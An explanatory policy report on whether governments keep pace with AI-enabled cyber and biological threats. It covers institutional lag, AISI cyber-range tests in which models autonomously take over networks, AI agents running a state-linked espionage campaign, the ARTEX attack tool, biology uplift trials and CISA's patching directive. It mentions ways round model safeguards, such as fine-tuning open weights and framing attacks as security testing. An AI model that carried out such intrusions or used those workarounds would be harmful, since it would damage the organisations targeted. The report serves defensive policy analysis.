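# Are governments keeping pace with AI-enabled cyber and biological threats?

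## What does it mean for a government to lag behind a technology?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help people find and exploit flaws in software, and may lower some barriers to making biological weapons. Governments respond to such threats with rules, inspections, specialised agencies and emergency plans. These take time to set up, and AI systems keep improving in the meantime. Whether governments are keeping pace therefore depends largely on when their measures take effect compared with when the threats emerge.

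In a hypothetical case, researchers show on 1 January that a new AI model can break into the software hospitals use to keep patient records. Health officials accept on 1 April that the threat is serious. On 1 May, another developer puts an equally capable model on the internet for anyone to download. Officials order hospitals to repair the software on 1 June, and the last hospital finishes on 1 December. The government has acted fast by the usual standards of public administration, but for seven months criminals could use the model while some hospitals were still vulnerable.

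Institutional lag is the time between the day a capability is demonstrated and the day a public safeguard against its misuse works in practice. For the hospitals, that lag is eleven months. The AI in this story is a dual-use technology, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. The hospitals' own engineers would want the same model so they could find the flaws first. The capability appeared in a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers often keep such models on computers they control, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off customers.

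The model of 1 May was open-weight. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, so its developer cannot withdraw access. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that users can cheaply get round the model's safeguards, for example by training it a little more on new data. Websites that host the files can take them down. This hinders casual users, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

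Some safeguards aim to stop anyone from attempting harm. Others build resilience, the ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm when an attempt comes anyway. A hospital that can work on paper for a week and restore its records from an offline copy is resilient even if nobody catches the intruder. Bengio and colleagues, who had guidance from over 100 experts, define resilience a little more widely, adding the ability to adapt to future shocks, and give examples for each function:

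| | AI-enabled biological attack | AI-enabled cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screening of DNA orders and of the customers who place them | Multi-factor authentication, regular checks for flaws |
| Absorb | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Splitting networks so that an infection stays in one part |
| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Restoring systems from offline backups |
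| Adapt | Stronger international biosecurity arrangements | Incentives for better security, incident reporting |

Resistance and prevention overlap. The table lists screening DNA orders as a form of resistance, but screening can stop an attack before it starts.

### Why a published rule is not yet a safeguard

The hospitals' eleven months consist of separate delays, and each has its own causes.

| Part of the lag | Starts when | Ends when | Hospital case |
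|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Someone demonstrates the capability | Responsible officials accept that it matters | 3 months |
| Decision | Officials accept that it matters | A government issues a rule, an order or a budget | 2 months |
| Implementation | The government issues it | The people who must act on it have done the work | 6 months |
| Effect | They have done the work | The safeguard reduces harm in practice | 0 months |

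A government's lag continues after it publishes a rule, even though publication provides a clear date, because publication alone does not make hospitals safer. Rules often have a long delay built in between publication and effect. The European Union published the final version of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign it commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues did not expect full enforcement until the middle of that year, and judged it too early to assess what the code had done for resilience.

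The zero in the last row is a best case, because a measure can be carried out in full and still fail when something it depends on has failed. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline employees could not get to work by road or rail. Bengio and colleagues use the case to show how weakness in one system hinders recovery in another. They also found little concrete evidence about how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harm. For many real safeguards, then, nobody can yet give a date of effect, and that entry should stay blank.

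### The diffusion window

How much a delay matters depends on how long only a few people have the dangerous capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of five steps leading to harm: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs (such as a break-in), and wider damage follows. The diffusion window covers the early part of this chain, from a capability's first appearance in a frontier model to its wide availability.

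The window governments have to adapt to a new AI capability closes as the price of a given level of performance falls. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Bernardi and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and that by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 had used. Open-weight releases also close the window. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. Leaks can have the same effect, as when Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

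Setting the lag against the window gives a rough measure of exposure:

exposed time = max(0, institutional lag − diffusion window)

For the hospitals, the lag is 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 months and the window is 4 months, which leaves 7 months of exposure. If the repairs had been complete by 1 April, subtracting the window from the lag would have given minus one. The formula counts negative results as zero because finishing early in one place does not cancel exposure in another. The formula is a bookkeeping device, not an established statistic.

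The subtraction also assumes that both clocks start on the same day, which may not be true. If a capability sat unnoticed in a frontier model for two months before anyone demonstrated it, the window was already open, so those two months should be added to the result. Even if the result is zero, there may still be risk, because someone could trick the frontier model itself into helping, or steal it.

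The window can also be shorter than the time between model releases suggests. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a weaker model caught up with a stronger one without new training because users gave it more computing time per question or better tools. A small open Qwen model matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini in this way. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

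Governments and developers can reduce exposure by shortening the lag or lengthening the window. One way to lengthen the window is staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model step by step. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest using the window for defence, by having frontier models find and fix software flaws before widely available models can exploit them.

### What a delay costs when capability doubles

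A fixed delay matters more when the technology is moving quickly. Suppose a measured capability doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace on some measures, and a safeguard comes fifteen months late, about the length of the overrun on US rules for DNA screening. The capability doubles 3.75 times during the delay, which multiplies it by about 13. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the capability doubles every seven months, the same delay gives a factor of about 4.4, and if it doubles every year, about 2.4.

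A 13-fold rise in the length of task that an AI system can complete does not mean a 13-fold rise in danger. Task length measures what a system can do, and damage also depends on what happens after the system is developed. A cybercriminal still needs a target with an unfixed flaw, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Defenders also get better tools. Leading systems solve some very hard problems but fail at some easy ones, so their average performance may rise while they still fail at a step that an attacker needs.

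An average can also understate the importance of a gain. If AI could already help with nine of a plan's ten steps, a small improvement on the last one matters more than the average suggests. So the 13-fold figure shows how outdated a rule may be when it takes effect, since its drafters had a much weaker system in front of them, but it is not an estimate of expected harm.

### Older ideas about the same problem

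In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the years in which laws and customs that suited old material conditions persist after those conditions have changed. His main test was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's negligence. Ogburn thought these rules were tolerable when workers used hand tools, but estimated that industry had outgrown them sometime between 1850 and 1870. Laws that paid injured workers almost automatically had replaced them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. He estimated that about 3,500 men died in industrial accidents in 1870, assuming the death rates of the 1910s already held then.

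Two details of his account bear on AI. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so the American delay was not due to a lack of ideas. Maryland and Montana passed limited laws in 1902 and 1909 that courts then struck down, a clear example of published rules that did not become lasting safeguards.

Ogburn had trouble fixing the date when a lag began. Industry grew gradually, and he admitted that he could not say exactly when compensation laws had become necessary. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, critics attacked cultural lag as subjective, and it stayed popular partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure. It was briefly revived when atomic power arrived. The criticism applies fully to AI. The length of a lag depends in large part on the day chosen as the one when a capability was "demonstrated", so any figure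 for lag should come with its two dates and the reason for choosing them.

Ogburn wrote as though earlier action would nearly always have been better. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave a reason to doubt this in a 1980 book. While a technology is young, people can still steer it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the harms are hard to foresee because young technologies are still changing and their effects show only once people have built them into products and used them at scale.

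Collingridge followed the dilemma with advice on making mistakes easy to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few that are too big to abandon. Readers often take the dilemma as a reason for despair, and Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite it far more than they engage with the rest of the argument. Open-weight models fit Collingridge's advice only in part. They spread control among many people and keep alternatives available, but no one can reverse a release.

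A more recent label is the pacing problem, which people usually associate with the American legal scholar Gary Marchant. *Collingridge dilemma*, an encyclopedia entry, defines it as innovation increasingly outpacing laws and regulations. Under this definition the lag keeps growing, whereas Ogburn's half-century lag ended when the states passed their laws. If the pacing problem describes AI correctly, a government that always takes eleven months will fall further behind each time, because more happens in those eleven months.

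Bernardi and colleagues focus on preparing for the technology rather than steering it. They expect restrictions on models to become less practical as more developers can build them, so they ask what society can do once a capability has spread. It can avoid harmful use, by making it harder or less attractive to attempt; defend against it, so that an attempt fails; or remedy the damage if an attempt succeeds. For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance includes agreements between states to track and prosecute the attackers, defence includes AI tools that find and patch flaws, and remedy includes backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. This approach partly eases Collingridge's dilemma, because backup power is worth having even if the forecast about AI turns out wrong.

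### When delay does no harm

Some lag is harmless or even wise, because the threat may not be real yet. A laboratory demonstration by experts with time and money may be weak evidence of what a criminal can do, and a government then loses nothing by waiting for better evidence.

Private companies may also act before governments do. In 2025, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That same year, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one. Such measures would leave less for a later public rule to address. But this protection may be limited. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Bengio and colleagues observe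 that no single firm has much reason to pay for enough resilience, because the benefits are spread thinly across everyone.

Early rules can also be wrong, and wrong rules can harm people. Blocking an AI system from discussing virology might hinder a terrorist, but it might equally hinder students and the scientists who fight disease. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public open to serious harm.

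Not every delay is justified. A government that waits while it tests models, trains staff and drafts a ready-to-use rule differs from one that has not started work on the subject, even if both issue their rules on the same day. Governments can also prepare before a threat becomes widespread. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely.

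### What would count as evidence

The claim that institutions are falling behind is stronger than the claim that they are slow. It requires exposed time to grow from one round to the next, either because lags lengthen or because windows shrink while lags stay the same. Evidence for it would include safeguards that repeatedly begin to work only after a capability is widely available, attacks that succeed through flaws for which a remedy had existed for months, and deadlines that pass with nothing in place of the missing rule. Budgets are weaker evidence, but they have some value. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The comparison shows where the money goes, but not whether £4 million was too little.

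The claim would be weaker if safeguards worked in time, if lags shortened as officials gained practice, or if existing measures held against AI-assisted attacks without new rules. It would also be weaker if careful trials showed that AI gave would-be attackers little real help, because the lag would then have been measured from too early a date.

Counts of bills, strategies and summits don't show whether a government is keeping pace, because they only measure decisions. The absence of a catastrophe is almost as hard to interpret. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues warned against taking the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as proof of safety. That lack could mean that defences work, that attackers have not tried, or that the models are not yet capable enough, and a government deserves credit only in the first case.

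## How fast have AI's cyber and biological capabilities grown?

The evidence on AI's capabilities comes from laboratory tests, controlled trials and real attacks, which measure different things. Laboratory tests measure what a model can do when researchers give it a task and remove obstacles. Controlled trials measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available help, such as a search engine. Real attacks show what criminals and spies have done, but only when victims notice and report them. The evidence on cyber includes many laboratory tests and a growing record of real incidents. The evidence on biology comes from tests of knowledge and one sizeable randomised trial with novices, and there is no publicly known AI-assisted biological attack.

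### A simulated break-in with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, short exercises in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden item. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

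Each of these exercises tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore built a mock company network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

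In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos was twice as good as the older one, because a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily succeed 3 times in one set of ten and 6 times in the next. The Cooling Tower result is a clearer sign of progress. The improvement came without a new product launch, so a government that tests models only at launch could miss similar improvements.

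Both ranges were easy targets because nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and each attack began inside the network, as though someone had already broken in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

### How quickly the tasks have lengthened

AISI measures the pace of progress with a time horizon, which is the length of self-contained hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need to complete it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

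In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

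The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures AI on software engineering. But AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the upper limit of that model's ability.

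AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that performance would keep improving with more. The published horizons therefore understate what the newest models can do, though the limit makes models from different years comparable.

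### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a tougher range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

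| AISI's report | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
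| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median time and cost per success also fell, from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November.

Several conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was there to respond, one Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. However, AISI noted that a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could have improved the results.

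Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations without human help.

Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, tests whether they can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model at least doubled the older GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on easy challenges (from 14% to 63%), medium ones (15% to 30%) and hard ones (17% to 39%). Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for an AI.

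On OpenAI's own risk scale, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". In September it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, according to OODA Loop.

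These are a company's judgements about its own product, and a frightening label can also serve as advertising. Sceptics made a similar complaint about Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but a weaker one to the claim that capability rose, because a fluke is less likely when two companies reach the same level within weeks. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, and these have become stricter. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

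### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to spy on about thirty organisations. A few of the break-ins succeeded. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the American policy institute IAPS, reports that AI agents (models that take actions on a computer instead of only answering questions) carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. That figure comes from Anthropic and measures the amount of work, not its difficulty, so the remaining 10 to 20% may well have included the most important decisions.

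In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a program for authorised security testing, on the code-sharing site GitHub, where attackers could download it. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against targets including banks, hospitals and government bodies. Some of them went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

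IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* cautions that the FBI's figures should be read carefully. In one campaign, attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts of a backup service, but the FBI did not say how many attempts succeeded. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but did not establish how many belonged to criminals.

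CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, followed on 30 November, saying it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, CISA did not say how many incidents there were or name the federal agencies affected. It stressed that the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations without changing their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. It referred readers to its existing patching directive for fixing those vulnerabilities.

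British officials describe the same pattern. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some of the attacks broke into systems or knocked services offline, but none of the flaws involved was new. In its annual report in November, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-powered ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, would hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

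Faster attacks on a larger scale can do a lot of damage even if every technique is old. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, explains that skilled attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. AI agents are cheap enough to examine small organisations closely too, such as a town council with an old, forgotten website that no skilled attacker would once have bothered to look at.

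No one yet knows how much the number of attacks has grown. CISA published no count for 2026 or any earlier year. Current AI attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed, so part of the reported rise may come from attacks being easier to notice. Some of the most serious cases are unconfirmed. *The New York Times* reported that American officials suspected hackers linked to China of using a tool called ARTEX in breaches of FBI and Agriculture Department systems. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's alert did not connect ARTEX to those breaches, and China denies involvement.

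The dates are more certain than the counts. The first known abuse of ARTEX came about a month after its release, and the FBI's public warning came about three months later. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, after reports of misuse, but copies and a commercial version were already circulating.

### How long the strongest models stay scarce

In AISI's December test, models invented new approaches, but in the same weeks officials described attackers using old ones. This is probably partly because the attackers used different models. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that when the FBI analyzed attackers' own ARTEX installations, it most often found Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are capable and cheap, and they showed no visible safeguards when the user described the work as security testing. If the choice of model does explain part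 of the difference, the attacks of late 2026 reflect what cheap models could do, and the frontier models' abilities have yet to reach most attackers.

An open-weight model that AISI tested in 2026 did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and about as well on cyber ranges as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI estimates that open-weight models now trail the frontier in cyber by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

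AISI warns against assuming that the same delay applies outside cyber. Estimates of the delay also vary with what is measured. On Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities, open-weight models trailed by about three months on average in October 2025.

If the 4-to-7-month delay holds, open-weight models would have matched the original Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh of the NCSC similarly told British organisations that the capability seen in the Zero Energy test would reach open-weight models during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

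Attackers do not always have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. The NCSC found some buying access to models from illegal resellers, and Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents searching for other people's credentials for commercial AI models. A developer can cut off a stolen account once it notices the theft, but until then the thief can use a stronger model than the open-weight ones available.

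### Biology: good answers, uncertain help

Frontier AI models now far outscore human experts on AISI's biology questions. People with doctorates or equivalent professional experience got 38% right in biology and 48% in chemistry. Their low biology score suggests that the questions were hard, or covered more specialities than one person knows. A model can recall more than a single expert and still give poor help in the laboratory. AISI says that knowledge is far from sufficient to match the support a trained researcher gives. It also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and solve problems when experiments go wrong, and reports considerable progress on both.

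In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or ordinary internet resources for tasks that together represented a virology workflow. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

The result counts against a dramatic effect from the AI but leaves room for a moderate one. The AI appeared to make no difference or to hinder participants slightly, but if the two groups were about equal in size, only four people finished with the AI and five without it. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would reliably detect an effect only if the AI raised completion from 6.6% to more than 20%.

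The researchers also looked at the separate tasks, where more people succeeded and there was more to compare. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from about 0.7 to 2.6. A value of 1 means no effect, so the data fit a modest hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling, and the trial does not settle whether AI helps novices.

The trial also cannot establish what effect the models of 2026 have. Participants used models that were several months old when the results appeared, and companies have since released several generations. Newer models may explain a failed experiment better or notice a mistake sooner. They may also make little difference if novices fail mainly because they lack hands-on practice, and stricter safeguards may make the models less likely to help. These changes could increase or reduce the help novices get, so nobody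 can extrapolate from the 2025 result, the way AISI does for cyber, without a second trial for comparison.

AI has had clearer success when experts use it. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models trained on genetic sequences had designed whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. AI can therefore design a complete, working virus, though a very small one, and the same ability to write new sequences makes DNA orders harder to screen. However, specialists chose a well-studied virus as the starting point and did the laboratory work, so the experiment is some evidence of what a skilled team could attempt but almost none of what a novice could.

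Developers separate these cases in their own rules. Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new and potentially far worse ones. In June 2026 it said Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards but had not crossed CB-2. The extra safeguards that companies added in 2025 were also a sensible precaution and don't show how much the models would help an attacker.

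### When the clock starts

The dates from which to measure governments' lag on cyber threats are fairly easy to defend. An AI-run espionage campaign became public in November 2025, a model took over a weakly defended network in April 2026, and two models took over a hardened one by December. A government body ran both network tests and published the tests' flaws. Agencies in two countries have since described real attacks using AI, although none has shown how many such attacks there are.

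Biology has no comparable date to count from. Governments would look slow if we counted from the first models that outscored experts on written questions, but it has not yet been proven that AI helps a novice in the laboratory. The evidence is thinner than for cyber partly because it is much harder to collect. AISI can let a model attack a mock network a dozen times, whereas a biology trial needs laboratories, weeks of work and well over a hundred volunteers, and no responsible researcher would have them make a real weapon. Weak evidence of uplift is therefore a poor reason to assume that there is none.

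## Can governments patch software before attackers exploit it?

The AI-assisted attacks that American and British officials described in late 2026 mostly exploited known flaws, so prompt patching could have stopped many of them. The US government has set patching deadlines for its own agencies for years. In June 2026 it cut the deadline for the most dangerous flaws from two or three weeks to three days. That is fast for a large organisation, but attackers sometimes need less than an hour.

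### From flaw to fix

A friendly researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes and publishes a fix, called a patch. Every organisation that uses the software must then work out which of its machines run it, test that the patch breaks nothing, install it and often restart the machines. Attackers can start work the day the patch is published. They compare the old code with the new to see what the maker changed, write an exploit and scan the internet for machines that still run the old version. Sometimes attackers find a flaw before the maker does and can exploit it while no patch exists. Such a flaw is called a zero-day.

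AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, and it helps attackers write exploits and software makers write fixes. It helps less with installation, which can mean waiting for a supplier, scheduling downtime for a public service, or finding a forgotten server. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which set the three-day limit, warns that attackers' use of AI may further narrow the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

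Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, show how quickly software flaws can now become exploitable. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a digest of reports by WIRED and The Guardian, traces some of the underlying weaknesses to 2024, when researchers judged them too complex to exploit. In early August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI tools and their own expertise to build working exploits. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz, another security company, told WIRED that the bug had gone unaddressed because no human attacker could use it.

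PHP's developers, OpenAI, Wiz and others spent about two months coordinating a response to the flaws, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. The developers released the patch on 21 October. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before disclosure, so details of the flaws had probably begun to leak. It counted tens of thousands more in the first 45 minutes after disclosure, and soon millions.

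Most attempts to exploit the PHP flaws fail, and for several days it was unclear whether any had succeeded. On 24 October the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack, although Amazon's security team had described broad exploitation. By 27 October CISA and outside researchers had confirmed successful attacks (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October, eight days after the patch came out, to deal with the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

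### What Directive 26-04 requires

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Such directives are compulsory for federal civilian agencies but do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence agency systems.

The new directive replaced two older ones, from 2019 and 2021. The 2019 directive was titled *Vulnerability Remediation Requirements for Internet-Accessible Systems* (CISA, 2026). The 2021 directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA set a deadline for each flaw on the list, and agencies had to report their progress. They faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

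Under the 2026 directive, an agency asks four yes-or-no questions about each flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from scouting for targets to breaking in?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the software, or see everything on the system, rather than gain only partial control?

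The answers determine the deadline. The three-day limit doesn't apply only to flaws that meet all four criteria, although some news reports mention it only for those. The table below rearranges the 16 possible combinations of answers from CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide for those applying the directive.

| | Neither automatable nor total control | Automatable only | Total control only | Both |
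|---|---|---|---|---|
| On KEV list, system exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days + check | 3 days + check |
| On KEV list, system not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Not on list, system exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not on list, system not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

Any flaw that meets at least three of the four criteria must be fixed within three days. Being on the KEV list has the strongest effect of any single criterion, because it sets a 14-day deadline even if the flaw meets none of the others. A flaw that gives an attacker total control but meets no other criterion can wait until the system's next major upgrade or rebuild.

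"Check" in the table stands for forensic triage, a search for signs that someone has already broken in. Agencies must do it for listed flaws that give an attacker total control if the system is also exposed or the attack can be automated. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* explains that patching generally does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The directive is vague about what triage involves, but IANS's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says it will probably consist mainly of searching logs for known traces of an attack.

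Patching a device and checking it for a break-in within three days is hard. In autumn 2026 attackers broke into Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets staff reach an office network from outside. Ivanti's own checking tool did not detect their activity, so a clean result did not prove that a device was safe. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) relays advice from Rapid7, a security company, to save memory and logs before restarting a device, where feasible. An agency that rushes to patch and restart may destroy the evidence it needs to detect a break-in.

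The directive takes effect in three phases. Agencies had to start updating their policies at once, and had 60 days to revise their procedures for finding and fixing flaws. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines in the table. By then they must also identify and label every system that outsiders can reach. CISA will review the deadlines every fiscal year and report annually on progress to the homeland security secretary, the White House budget director and the national cyber director.

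### Where the answers come from

An agency needs good data to apply the table. Each publicly known flaw gets an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database. For each identifier, CISA publishes answers to three of the four questions, partly through a service called Vulnrichment. Agencies must answer the fourth question, about exposure, themselves because only they know how their networks are arranged.

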